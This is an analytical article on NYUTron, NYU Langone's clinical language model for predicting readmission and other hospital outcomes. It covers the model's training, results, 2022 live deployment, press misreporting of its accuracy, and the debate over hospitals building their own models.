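# Eric Oermann on NYUTron and the case for hospital-built language models

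## What NYUTron is and how it makes predictions

Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon who specialises in brain and spine tumours, and an associate professor at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, where his post also covers radiology and data science. According to Fordham University's profile, *Eric Oermann*, his research applies artificial intelligence to clinical care.

NYUTron is a language model that Oermann and colleagues built at NYU Langone Health, a New York system with four hospitals and 350 outpatient sites. A language model is a neural network that learns patterns in language from large amounts of text. NYUTron reads a clinician's free-text note about a patient and estimates the probability of a single event, such as the patient's return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented the model in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction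 engines*, published in *Nature* with Oermann as senior author. Four of the authors worked for NVIDIA, whose hardware the team used, according to NYU Langone Health's *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care*. Oermann declared consulting work for Sofinnova and Google, income from Merck & Co. and Mirati Therapeutics, and equity in Artisight, which makes software for hospital operations.

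### Why few predictive models reach the ward

Physicians have used predictive rules for decades, and most of these rules rely on structured data, the coded or numerical fields of the electronic health record (EHR), such as age, diagnosis codes, laboratory values and length of stay. Someone has to find the right fields, clean them and keep supplying them in the format the model requires. Jiang and colleagues partly blame this work for what researchers call the last-mile problem, in which teams train, test and publish medical prediction algorithms but never deploy the overwhelming majority of them. In Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A*, Oermann said that when a clinician or an executive at his hospital asks for a model, people often spend months looking for features to pull out of the EHR or to engineer into it.

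Even a simple rule can lack the data it needs. LACE, a standard score for readmission risk, uses only four items: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (the patient's burden of chronic disease) and the number of emergency visits in the previous six months. The comorbidity item comes from the Charlson index, a score calculated from diagnosis codes, but 22% of hospital stays at NYU had no such codes.

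Notes, on the other hand, exist for every patient, and they already combine the history, the test results and the physician's reading of them. Oermann told Ahmed (2023), in *'AI doctor' better at predicting patient outcomes, including death*, that the team began by asking "can we start with medical notes as our source of data". In the Healthcare Innovation interview, he gave the example of nursing leaders who wanted to predict how well-fed patients were, and said he would not know where to begin with any other kind of model.

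### From a note to a probability

The team first pulled 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients from the EHR. Clinicians at the four hospitals had written the notes between January 2011 and May 2020, and the notes totaled 4.1 billion words. The team removed billing notes and empty ones and otherwise used the text as written.

Next came pretraining, in which the model learns from unlabelled text. NYUTron uses the BERT design, which Google researchers released in 2018, and has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Software splits the notes into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and groups them into blocks of 512. It hides 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict them. In "patient takes ____ for atrial fibrillation", for example, the words on both sides narrow down the answer. After a wrong guess, the training procedure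 adjusts the parameters slightly. Because the hidden word is the correct answer, the method can use millions of notes without anyone labelling them. The team stopped after three weeks, when further passes over the notes were barely helping.

To make the gap-filling model predict patient outcomes, the team fine-tuned it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. They replaced the part of the network that had produced the missing words with a simple classifier with random starting values, then trained the whole network again on notes with known outcomes. For readmission, they collected 506,740 discharge notes, set some aside for testing, and labelled each one by whether the patient had a new admission note within 30 days, for any cause. No physician had to judge these cases, since the outcome was already in the record. The team excluded notes from rehabilitation, dialysis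 and palliative care because those stays were not acute admissions.

It repeated the procedure for every other task. NYUTron is therefore a set of models, each fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained base. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, lists this arrangement as one of NYUTron's limitations.

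NYUTron is an encoder model. It converts a passage into a numerical summary, and a classifier converts that summary into a probability between 0 and 1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on decoder models, which produce text word by word in reply to a prompt. NYUTron writes no text and takes no instructions, so it cannot invent a sentence about a patient, but it also gives no written reasons for its predictions.

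The team had to choose a threshold to turn the model's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. For readmission it chose 0.07, at which the model caught more than 80% of the readmissions in a validation set. This threshold is low enough that the model can flag a patient whose predicted risk is below average, since about 11% of discharged patients at NYU return within 30 days. The team kept it when it connected the model to the live record system in 2022.

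For predictions, the team cut each note off at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. In pretraining, it had instead split long notes into full blocks of 512 tokens and discarded only the remainder, so a note of 1,100 tokens supplied two blocks. The discharge notes in the readmission dataset average about 960 words (487 million words over 506,740 notes), so more than half of an average note never enters the model. Jiang and colleagues trimmed long notes to 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and found that predictions improved as the model received more text, so a longer window might help further. In 2026, however, Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared truncated with full-length notes and found no statistically significant difference. But they used models without any fine-tuning for the task (zero-shot), which did much worse on most of these tasks than fine-tuned ones, so it is hard to infer how much a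 fine-tuned model loses from truncation.

### Results on five tasks

Jiang and colleagues report their main results as AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted within 30 days than to a randomly chosen patient who was not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. At 80%, the model correctly ranks four out of five pairs of patients like these. That doesn't mean it is right about 80% of patients or catches 80% of readmissions, since both of those figures depend on the score threshold used to flag patients.

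The figures below are medians of five training runs. All come from a temporal test, which uses notes written later than the labelled training notes.

| Task | Time of prediction | AUC | Gain over structured baseline | Data in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day readmission | Discharge | 79.9% | 5.36 points | All four LACE items |
| Death in hospital | Admission | 94.9% | 7.43 points | 13 fields, several standard ones missing |
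| Comorbidity index, in bands | Admission | 89.4% | No baseline | None |
| Length of stay, in four bands | Admission | 78.7% | 12.3 points | 12 fields, diagnosis missing |
| Initial insurance denial | Admission | 87.2% | 14.7 points | 12 fields, six from the source model missing |

The comorbidity task has no baseline because it was meant to estimate the comorbidity index when the diagnosis codes were absent. For the other four tasks, the team fed structured data into XGBoost, a widely used method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

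How much the gains mean depends on how good these baselines were, and some lacked important information. The baseline for hospital deaths used fields from two intensive-care severity scores, SAPS2 and APACHE2, but the team could not obtain urine output, the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness), ventilator use or the presence of metastatic cancer. A physician would want to know all of these before estimating a patient's chance of survival. The length-of-stay baseline lacked the diagnosis, which is not always available when the admission note is written. Only the readmission baseline had every item of the rule it came from, and NYUTron's gain is smallest on that task. That rule is also short, and a structured model with more fields might have come closer to NYUTron's performance.

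But the fields were missing because the team could not readily get them out of NYU's own record system, which is the same difficulty Oermann complains about. A hospital building the structured model would have had the same gaps. So the table is decent evidence that notes beat the structured data a hospital can easily get, but weaker evidence that they beat structured data in general.

Text alone does not explain the gain either. When the team gave XGBoost word frequencies from the same discharge notes, its AUC was 12.8 points below NYUTron's, which also put it below the four-item LACE model. Pretraining greatly reduced the number of labelled notes needed to reach an AUC of about 75%, from 100,000 for a BERT network without pretraining to 10,000 for NYUTron. With only 100 or 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron did about as well as LACE, but its lead grew with more. Between 10,000 and 392,336 examples,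 NYUTron's AUC rose another 2.15 points, while LACE's rose 0.63.

Death in hospital was the easiest outcome to predict. In *Predicting 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Using Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Scarlat and Campion (2025) found that trained machine-learning models, off-the-shelf language models and physicians also did better on death than on readmission, using a different set of records. Even with a high AUC, a model can produce many false alarms for each correct warning, because fewer than 2% of the admissions in NYU's data end in death.

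### Why the random test flattered the model

Jiang and colleagues also ran a random test, in which the test notes came from the same years as the training notes. The model scored 84.13% on readmission in this test, against 80.2% on the temporal test. (The 79.9% in the table is the median over five runs.) The difference of about four points is nearly as large as the model's advantage over LACE.

In a random test, a note from March 2019 may be in the training set and another from the same ward and week in the test set. The two notes are likely to share physicians, phrasing and the illnesses going around at the time. A model in use does not have this advantage, because every note it processes is newer than its training notes. The team therefore chose the model for the live study by its performance on the temporal test. All the models they tried did worse on later notes, but the language models'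 performance fell more than the LACE model's. This may be because the way clinicians write changes faster than the meaning of LACE's four coded items, though Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### The comparison with six physicians

The same paper reports a small comparison between NYUTron and six physicians. The physicians read 20 discharge summaries, with no time limit, and answered yes or no to whether each patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Eleven of the 20 patients had been readmitted.

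Jiang and colleagues summarise the answers with the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of returning patients whom the physician or model flagged, with precision, the share of flagged patients who did return. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a poor value for either pulls it down. The median F1 was 77.8% for NYUTron and 62.8% for the physicians. Median recall was 81.8% for NYUTron and 50% for the physicians, and both had a median false alarm rate of one in nine patients who did not return. The model's medians cannot all describe a single run, since flagging nine of eleven returning patients with one false alarm would give an F1 of 85.7%.

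One physician beat the model. Oermann told Ahmed that this was the most senior of the group, "a very famous physician" with "superhuman performance". He concluded that the technology is more valuable for raising the baseline than for outdoing the best doctors.

With so few cases, a single readmission moves recall by nine points. In this sample, 55% of patients had been readmitted, about five times the normal rate. A physician who expects readmission to be uncommon, and so rarely predicts it, will do badly on such a set, whereas the team had set the model's threshold to catch most readmissions. The 20 summaries also came from the random test set, which was the easier one for NYUTron. Jiang and colleagues call the doctors "six attending physicians" in the main text, but their Methods section lists three attending neurosurgeons, two neurosurgery residents and one intensive-care resident. None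 is listed as a specialist in general internal medicine.

In a much larger comparison, *Man vs. Machine*, Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021) asked 106 clinicians at a public hospital in Dallas to forecast readmission for their own patients over 1,183 hospital stays, and compared the forecasts with those of a structured model with 24 variables. Both reached an AUC of 66%, and combining the clinicians' forecasts with the model's score raised it to 70%. The clinicians caught 43.9% of the readmissions and the model 75.2%, but the clinicians correctly identified 79% of the patients who were not readmitted, against 48.9% for the model. The model was not a language model, so the tie does not carry over to NYUTron, but the clinicians' results do suggest that the NYU physicians' low recall was not peculiar to neurosurgeons.

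## The 2022 live study and how it was reported

From January to April 2022, Oermann's team ran NYUTron inside NYU Langone's live record system and compared its readmission predictions with what happened to the patients. The study showed that NYUTron could run in a working hospital and that it ranked new patients by readmission risk almost as well as it had ranked earlier ones. The team did not test whether using the model improved anyone's care.

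### From the physician's signature to an email

The process starts when a physician signs a discharge summary in Epic, the commercial software that holds NYU Langone's EHR. Epic sends the text and a label specifying the readmission model to the team's own server through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data between programs. The server strips out leftover web formatting, tokenises and truncates the text, and runs the model. A second server writes the prediction to a database and generates an email to the physician who signed the summary.

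Jiang and colleagues call the first server NYUTriton. It uses a modified version of Triton, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, on a single machine with two RTX 3090 graphics cards, which are sold mainly for gaming. After the team converted NYUTron to a faster format, a prediction took less than a millisecond. This setup solves part of the last-mile problem because nobody has to prepare data between the signature and the prediction.

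The emails make the study harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues describe it as single-arm, meaning it had no comparison group, and non-interventional, meaning it prescribed no change in care. But a physician who learns that a patient is likely to return to the hospital might well arrange an earlier appointment. Jiang and colleagues present the email as a step in the system but don't state whether physicians received any during the study's four months, or what they did about them. In June 2023, NVIDIA wrote that the model had processed more than 50,000 discharges and was emailing its predictions to physicians.

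If physicians did act on the emails during the study, the accuracy figures may be slightly too low, because a warning that prevented a return to the hospital would count as a false alarm. The study could not have detected this benefit because it had no comparison group of physicians who worked without the emails.

### Accuracy and workload

The hospitals discharged patients 29,286 times in the four months, and 3,271 of these discharges (11.17%) were followed by a return within 30 days. NYUTron's AUC was 78.7%, about one point below its result on the temporal test, so that test was a good guide to live performance, much better than the random test. Jiang and colleagues report no LACE score for the same patients, so the size of NYUTron's lead over a structured model in live use is unknown.

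At the threshold of 0.07, NYUTron's recall was 82.3% and its precision was 20.58%. It correctly flagged 2,692 readmissions, so at that precision it flagged about 13,080 discharges in total.

| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | about 10,390 | about 13,080 |
| Not flagged | 579 | about 15,625 | about 16,205 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

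(In one passage of their Methods, Jiang and colleagues put the correctly predicted readmissions at 3,298. That is more than the number of readmissions, whereas 2,692 fits the recall they report.)

The model flagged 45% of all discharges. About 20.6% of the flagged patients were readmitted, compared with 3.6% of the others, so it clearly did better than flagging 45% of patients at random, which would have caught 45% of the readmissions. But about four out of five flags were wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on what a hospital does when a patient is flagged.

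Phoning each flagged patient would be practical. NYUTron produced about 109 flags a day across the whole system, and if each call took 15 minutes, the calls would occupy three or four full-time staff. NYU Langone has used such calls before. One of its trial registrations describes care coordinators phoning patients one to three days after discharge. Coordinators could use NYUTron's predictions to decide whom to call first.

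More intensive help for every patient NYUTron flagged would have to prevent about 385 to 525 readmissions to pay for itself, or 14% to 19% of those the model correctly predicted. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), which uses readmission as one of its examples, cites earlier literature that puts the cost of a readmission at $15,000 to $17,000 and that of structured support after discharge at $500 to $600 per patient per year. At those prices, supporting every flagged patient would cost between $6.5 million and $7.8 million. The break-even estimate is rough and relies on second-hand prices, but a trial could use it as a target.

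At this threshold, keeping every flagged patient one extra night would fill about 109 beds each night, 87 of them with people who would not have returned anyway. That would leave fewer beds free, although Oermann told NVIDIA that running a hospital is "in some ways like managing a hotel" and that better predictions mean more beds.

The flag also comes late for that purpose, because by the time a physician signs the discharge summary, the patient is about to leave or has already left. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024), a later study of readmission at four New York hospitals, used admission notes instead because they are available earlier. Jiang and colleagues suggest matching the response to the risk, with follow-up calls for low-risk patients and more care to avoid premature discharge for high-risk ones. Identifying the high-risk patients would require a much higher threshold than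 0.07.

### The review of 100 readmissions

After the study, physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had predicted. For each case they read the discharge note and the readmission note, then answered a fixed set of questions. They classed 61 as unplanned. Fifty would have counted against the hospital under the rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that penalises hospitals for high readmission rates, and the reviewers judged 27 of those 50 preventable. Three of the 27 patients had *Clostridioides difficile* enterocolitis, a contagious bowel infection associated with healthcare. About 12 of the 61 patients with unplanned readmissions died or suffered an adverse event after returning, and the reviewers considered half of these events preventable.

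It is tempting to apply the 27% to all 2,692 caught readmissions and conclude that NYUTron found more than 700 preventable ones in four months. But the way the team chose the cases rules this out. In their main text, Jiang and colleagues call the 100 cases randomly sampled. In their Methods, they explain that they took 20 from each of the five largest departments: the ten with the highest predicted probabilities and the ten with the lowest. The sample therefore leaves out everyone in the middle, and it gives obstetrics and gynaecology the same weight as internal medicine whatever their actual shares of readmissions. The true proportion of preventable cases could be well above or below 27%. (The two parts of the article also disagree on the number of reviewers, six in one and ten in the other.)

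The reviewers also knew that every patient had been readmitted, which makes a premature discharge easier to spot. They worked in pairs, with a third physician settling disagreements, which guards against one person's odd judgement but not against hindsight. They did not review any false alarms, so there is no estimate of how many of those 10,390 patients might have benefited from a call.

A less noticed result of the review is that NYUTron gave planned readmissions a mean probability of 82.1%, compared with 31.9% for unplanned ones. This is likely because discharge summaries often mention a planned return, such as the next round of chemotherapy, and the training labels counted returns for any cause. Some of the model's success may therefore come from detecting planned returns already in the notes. If a hospital raised the threshold to get a shorter list, the list could fill with patients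 it had asked to come back. The sample is too unusual to show how large this effect is across the hospital, but training a model only on unplanned readmissions would avoid the problem.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the readmitted patients whom NYUTron had flagged were 6.02 times as likely to die in hospital as patients admitted over roughly the same period, and stayed 2.93 days longer. These patients were evidently very sick, but the comparison does not show whether an earlier warning would have changed anything for them.

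### Over-reliance and the missing trial

Jiang and colleagues worry that physicians and administrators could rely on NYUTron too much because it fits so smoothly into their existing work. Over the four months of live use, staff would have been wrong 579 times if they had treated the absence of a flag as an all-clear, and about 10,390 times if they had treated every flag as correct. The team recommends continuously supervising how staff use the predictions and monitoring whether the model's performance drifts over time.

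They also write that the "ultimate validation" has to come from randomised controlled trials of interventions tied to the predictions. In June 2023, NVIDIA reported that Oermann's team was planning a trial to test whether such interventions reduce readmissions. Later that month, Oermann told Healthcare Innovation that the next steps included a clinical trial and more than 100 other prediction tasks. No published result of that trial had been found by December 2026.

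A shortage of patients can hardly be the reason. Suppose half of the flagged patients received extra help and this lowered their readmission rate by a tenth, from 20.6% to 18.5%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 5,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. NYUTron flagged more than enough patients for both groups in four months. NYU Langone can also run this kind of trial, since it has already enrolled 3,267 patients in a randomised test of its phone calls after discharge. Paying for the extra help and getting busy wards to deliver it consistently may well be harder than finding the patients.

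### What NYU uses NYUTron for now

The clearest recent evidence of NYUTron in use concerns a task other than readmission. In the April 2026 presentation *AI in Healthcare*, Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs, who leads work on applied machine learning at NYU Langone and co-authored the *Nature* paper, described NYUTron as live for general internal medicine inpatients, where it predicts who will need a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The presentation does not mention readmission, but this is only weak evidence that the readmission tool is no longer in use, since NYU Langone had 128 AI models live at the time and the slides cover only some of them.

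In the newer tool, a general-purpose GPT model first condenses the admission note into a summary of seven risk factors, such as the patient's living situation and cognitive state, and NYUTron then predicts the destination from that summary. Staff see "High", "Intermediate" or "Low" in their patient list and can hover over it to read the summary. Unlike the readmission emails, the prediction arrives near the start of the stay, when there is still time to plan, and comes with some context that a clinician can check.

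NYU Langone Health's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* gives this method's accuracy as 88%. The figure is not very informative on its own, because about 15% of NYU Langone's patients go to a skilled nursing facility, so a rule that predicted "home" for everyone would be right about 85% of the time. A more useful finding is that nurse case managers, who read the summaries without seeing the predictions, were 13.5 times more likely to pick out a patient whom the model had scored as high-risk. This shows agreement between the nurses and the model, though both worked from the same summaries.

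William Small, the physician who led the study, told NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2026), that earlier planning would get patients out of hospital sooner and reduce the time they spend waiting and exposed to infection. Like the effect on readmission, this has not yet been tested. According to NYU Langone Health, Small hopes for a randomised trial in which only some staff would see the prediction.

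### The press coverage of June 2023

Most of the errors in the coverage came from treating AUC as a share of patients. NYU Langone Health wrote in its press release that NYUTron "identified 85 percent" of the patients who died in hospital. Ahmed, reporting for the news agency AFP on the same day, put the share at 95%. Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 94.9% and give no threshold for predicting deaths, so neither share can come from the paper. The 85% may be a slip for 95%, since the 7% improvement given with it in the release matches the paper.

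The slip still spread. HealthDay (2023), a health news service, repeated the 85% in its story for consumers, though its story for physicians correctly gave a range of AUCs. Freethink, a technology site, went further and reported that traditional models had identified 78% of deaths, which is the 85 minus the 7. The structured baseline's actual AUC was about 87.5%.

The release also stated that NYUTron could predict 80% of readmissions. This looks like the AUC again, but it happens to be close to the live study's recall of 82.3%, so readers got roughly the right number. However, the release, AFP, HealthDay's consumer story and Freethink all left out the precision of 20.6%, so their readers would not have known that about four out of five of the model's warnings were false.

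The comparison with six physicians was also misreported. Fox, in *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions*, gave the model's "median accuracy score" as 77.8% and the physicians' as 62.8%, and Freethink also called these figures accuracy. They are F1 scores, and cannot be accuracy because with 20 cases any share of correct answers is a multiple of 5%, so a median of such shares must be a multiple of 2.5%. On a page for physicians, NYU Langone presented the comparison as part of the real-time deployment, but the physicians had read old discharge summaries. Ahmed described the tests between Manhattan and Brooklyn as taking place in "live environments", although they too used stored notes.

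Accounts also differ on where the model was running. Jiang and colleagues report four hospitals and NVIDIA reports six inpatient facilities, while Fox says the model was "still in testing" at three hospitals. The first two counts may cover the same places. Aphinyanaphongs's presentation lists Tisch Hospital, the Kimmel Pavilion and Hassenfeld Children's Hospital as separate inpatient locations. Counting those three as one hospital would reduce six to four, but Fox's figure of three is harder to explain.

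NVIDIA, which had helped build the model, also claimed an improvement of more than 10% over a "state-of-the-art" machine-learning model for readmission. The gain over LACE was about half that. The closest match in the paper is the 12.8-point gain over the word-frequency model, which was not state of the art.

AFP, HealthDay, Freethink and Fox quoted no outside researchers on the study. Fox quoted a programme coordinator at the University of Virginia's health system, but about that system's hospital-at-home scheme. The American Hospital Association's *Telling the Hospital Story* cited "experts" for the caution that NYUTron supports physicians' judgement and does not replace it, but in the NYU release that caution comes from Oermann. Freethink did include the warning about over-reliance and the need for randomised trials.

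Outside researchers were discussing how to validate such models at the time. *The Shaky Foundations of Large Language Models and Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, a 2023 review by Michael Wornow and colleagues at Stanford, examined 84 models trained on clinical text or structured records. It found that most teams had trained their models on small, narrow datasets or public biomedical text, and had tested them on tasks that revealed little about their value to a health system. The review called for evaluations based on measures that matter in healthcare. NYUTron compares well on training data, with ten years of notes from a whole hospital system, and its live test went further than a benchmark score. But the 2022 study did not measure how many readmissions the model prevents or how much staff time that takes, which a hospital would also want to know before adopting it.

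## The argument that hospitals should build their own models

In 2023, Oermann told NVIDIA that his team was using "medium-sized models trained on highly refined data". Most discussion of language models at the time was about very large ones trained on internet text. His group has since built a larger family of models, called Lang1, on NYU's records. In the paper presenting Lang1, Jiang, Chen and colleagues, with Oermann as senior author, argue for a shift from "renting intelligence" to "building institutional assets".

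Oermann doesn't think every hospital should train a model from scratch. In the same 2023 interview he conceded that some lack the resources, and said they could instead use rented processors to fine-tune a pretrained model such as NYUTron on a small sample of their own data. He said this was "within reach of almost everyone in healthcare". The *Nature* article gives the same advice to anyone short of computing power. The Lang1 paper limits its claim to health systems "with the capacity for in-house model development", and argues against relying exclusively on commercial models.

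"In-house" can mean several things, though. A hospital has at least four options:

- pretrain a model on its own notes and then fine-tune it, as NYU did;
- fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained;
- host an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, on its own servers and prompt it without further training;
- build a tool on a commercial model and pay the vendor for use.

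Pretraining takes far more computing than fine-tuning. NYUTron's pretraining used 24 NVIDIA A100 processors for three weeks, or about 12,100 processor-hours, while a fine-tuning run used eight for six hours, or 48 processor-hours. The case for hospitals building their own models therefore depends on what pretraining on their own notes adds beyond options that need less computing.

### Notes in place of data engineering

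Oermann's first premise is that using notes can eliminate the months of data work that usually precede a new predictive model. The best evidence comes from NYU, where the team built four more predictors in about a week once it had the readmission model, according to NVIDIA. This is plausible because every task used the same kind of text and the same training procedure.

But a new predictor also needs labels. For the five tasks, these came from deaths, dates of stay, diagnosis codes, new admissions and insurers' decisions, which hospitals already record for other purposes. Even so, the team had only about a year of labelled insurance claims, so the Lang1 study had 41,842 training notes for that task, compared with 362,259 for readmission. For Oermann's example of predicting how well-fed patients are, someone would first have to define "well-fed" and then find or write the labels.

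NYU's newer tool for predicting discharge to a nursing facility also brings back some manual selection of facts. According to NYU Langone Health, the team chose seven risk factors based on earlier studies, conversations with doctors and nurse case managers, and its own experience. Writing instructions for GPT to summarize these factors is probably much quicker than assembling database fields. The predictive models did better with the summaries, which were 94% shorter, than with the full notes, nearly all of which were too long for them.

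More importantly, this premise favours any language model, including ones the hospital didn't build. A hospital can give its notes to a commercial or open-weight model just as easily, and these models can make predictions zero-shot, without any labels. Whether a hospital should pretrain its own model depends on accuracy, cost and control.

### Clinical text and a hospital's own text

The second premise is that a model learns more from clinical text than from general text. Jiang and colleagues compared NYUTron with models pretrained on books and Wikipedia, with or without biomedical papers, and fine-tuned all of them on the same readmission labels. NYUTron's AUC was 2.37 to 3.23 points higher. The models without clinical text did about as well as a network with no pretraining.

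They also tested a model pretrained largely on notes from University of Florida Health. With the full set of labels, it reached 80.14% on NYU's patients and NYUTron 79.87%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. So another hospital's notes were as useful as NYU's own. (This is not a perfectly clean comparison of texts. The Florida model, GatorTron, has 345 million parameters, about three times as many as NYUTron, and its extra size may have made up for its less familiar notes.)

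NYUTron beat the Florida model when both had only 1,000 labelled examples. This advantage would matter for a rare disease or a newly recorded outcome, but it is uncertain because results at this size varied between runs by as much as 9 points for some models. Jiang and colleagues themselves conclude that enough local fine-tuning can adapt a model pretrained elsewhere, and that good fine-tuning data matter more than pretraining.

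*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested whether size alone could make up for a lack of training on clinical text. It compared 12 models on three tasks: judging whether one clinical statement follows from another, answering questions about radiology reports, and finding follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. A clinical model with 770 million parameters roughly matched a general one with 3 billion. On the radiology questions, for example, their F1 scores were 74.5% and 72.9%. But a clinical model with 220 million parameters could not match the 3-billion one, so size compensates to some extent.

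GPT-3, prompted with examples and not fine-tuned, scored 61.9% on the same radiology questions, compared with 75.9% for GatorTron. It outscored the clinical models when they had only 49 question-answer pairs to learn from. The study's clinical models were trained on Florida's notes and on MIMIC, a public collection of Boston hospital records that any qualified researcher can apply to use. These results support Oermann's preference for small clinical models, but they are also a good argument for fine-tuning a model that someone else built.

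### Lang1 against general-purpose models

Lang1 is the group's most thorough attempt to show that general-purpose models fall short. Unlike NYUTron, it is a decoder model, and it comes in sizes of 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues pretrained it on 80 billion tokens of clinical text and 627 billion tokens of web text, drawing equally on the two. The clinical text consists of 180 million notes, including pathology and radiology reports, on 11.7 million patients from 2003 to 2023.

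They tested it on ReMedE, a benchmark they built from 668,331 NYU notes. ReMedE covers the same five outcomes as NYUTron, and the main results use notes from 2024, which are later than the pretraining data. Each task follows a note with a multiple-choice question, such as whether the patient will return within 30 days, and uses the model's probabilities for the answer letters as the prediction.

Without fine-tuning, the models did badly on four of the five tasks, with AUCs between 36.6% and 71.7%. The exception was predicting death in hospital, where the best zero-shot model reached 94.2%. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat the best zero-shot result on every task, by 1.66 points for death and 23.66 for insurance denial. The zero-shot models included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

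The 23.66-point difference is a poor measure of what a hospital gains by pretraining, because Lang1 had been trained on thousands of labelled insurance claims and the models it was compared with had not. Lang1 was pretrained on billions of words of NYU's own notes, but it stayed near or below chance throughout pretraining when the team tested it zero-shot. It could predict these outcomes only after it was also trained on labelled examples.

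The comparison with other fine-tuned models is fairer. Lang1-1B outscored two of them, Llama 3.2 1B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, by 3.64 to 6.75 points. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as Lang1-1B and received the same full fine-tuning, so its lower score is good evidence that clinical pretraining still helps. Because of memory limits, the team fine-tuned the larger model only lightly, with low-rank adaptation. At their settings, this trains roughly 16 million parameters and leaves the other 70 billion unchanged, so its lower score is weaker evidence of what a large general model could do.

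The study has other limits:

- For fine-tuning, the team cut every note at 512 tokens to match NYUTron, which takes away the long-note capacity of the larger models.
- GPT-4o did not supply probabilities, so the team asked it each question ten times and counted the answers. Ten answers allow only eleven possible scores, too few to separate a patient with a 3% risk from one with an 8% risk. For most tasks it also answered for only 1,000 patients, about 18 of whom would have died at the usual rate.
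- Only NYU can run the benchmark for now, though the team plans to let outside researchers submit models.
- No fine-tuned rival had learned from another hospital's notes. The study therefore cannot tell whether NYU's own text was necessary, which is the question the Florida model raised in 2023.

The general-purpose models were also released in 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

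### Tests of newer models

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) give the most direct update in *MedJev*. They started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, that had been trained to return probabilities without writing text. They adapted it further on MIMIC notes, then tested it on MIMIC patients without giving it task labels. They compared it with standard models trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients.

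| Outcome | MedJev, no task labels | Unmodified Qwen3.5-9B | Best trained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day readmission | 67.1% | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Death in hospital | 92.6% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 68.8% | 66.4% | 73.4% |
| Emergency admission, predicted at triage | 74.5% | 75.6% | 80.9% |
| Emergency admission, predicted after 2 hours | 74.2% | 76.9% | 82.4% |

The figures are AUCs. As at NYU, the zero-shot models predicted death very well but did worse on outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates. A likely reason is that severe illness looks much the same everywhere, while length of stay also depends on local beds, staffing and habits. The small gap between MedJev and the trained model on readmission was not statistically significant.

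This is limited evidence against hospital-built models. One thousand labels is very few by NYU's standards, and NYUTron improved greatly with more. The models also received structured data, such as laboratory values and medications, written out as text, whereas NYUTron and Lang1 read clinicians' notes. MedJev had already been trained on notes from the hospital where Lee and colleagues tested it, although the unmodified Qwen model predicted readmission nearly as well.

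Other 2026 results are mixed. *ReMedi* (2026) reports near-random results from prompted models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asked to reason step by step about readmission, Gemini flagged 99.2% of the patients who returned but correctly cleared only 3.1% of the others. A fine-tuned model was right about 69.2% of patients, compared with 50.3% for Gemini. But a model that gives poor yes-or-no answers may still rank patients well by risk. MedJev gave patients an average 31.2% chance of dying when only 2.6% died, yet it ranked them very well. Lee and colleagues largely corrected its probabilities with 50 to 200 labelled examples. Gemini may have overestimated risk in the same way.

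*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) includes a test of Cedar on MIMIC. Cedar uses a language model without training labels. It trailed the best trained model by 4.1 points of AUC on readmission but beat all of them on death within a year. Neither difference is very reliable, because each task had 250 patients and there were only 62 readmissions. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a study of diagnosis in emergency departments, a fine-tuned model beat the best zero-shot one by 11 points of F1, although frontier models (the most capable general ones) found more of the correct diagnoses when allowed many guesses.

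*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested models on social-media posts, not hospital data. A small fine-tuned encoder, about the size of NYUTron, came within 1.5 points of Claude Sonnet 5. Specialised pretraining accounted for only 0.7 points of the encoder's score, so most of the benefit came from fine-tuning.

*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle route, in which a general-purpose model turns a patient's record into a numerical summary and a small classifier learns to predict the local outcome from it. A hospital can do this without any pretraining, but running the larger model takes more computation.

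Fine-tuning therefore still looks worthwhile for predicting readmission, length of stay and insurance denial, but much less necessary for predicting death. None of these tests compares a hospital-built model with a frontier model of late 2026 on the same notes, so it is unknown how much accuracy a hospital now gains by pretraining its own model.

### What a model costs

Jiang, Chen and colleagues estimate that training Lang1-1B cost about $180,000, using 64 NVIDIA H100 processors for roughly 30 days, or about $3.90 per processor-hour. They compare this to the cost of a routine IT upgrade at a large health system and call it "financially and operationally feasible and profitable", but give no figures for the profit.

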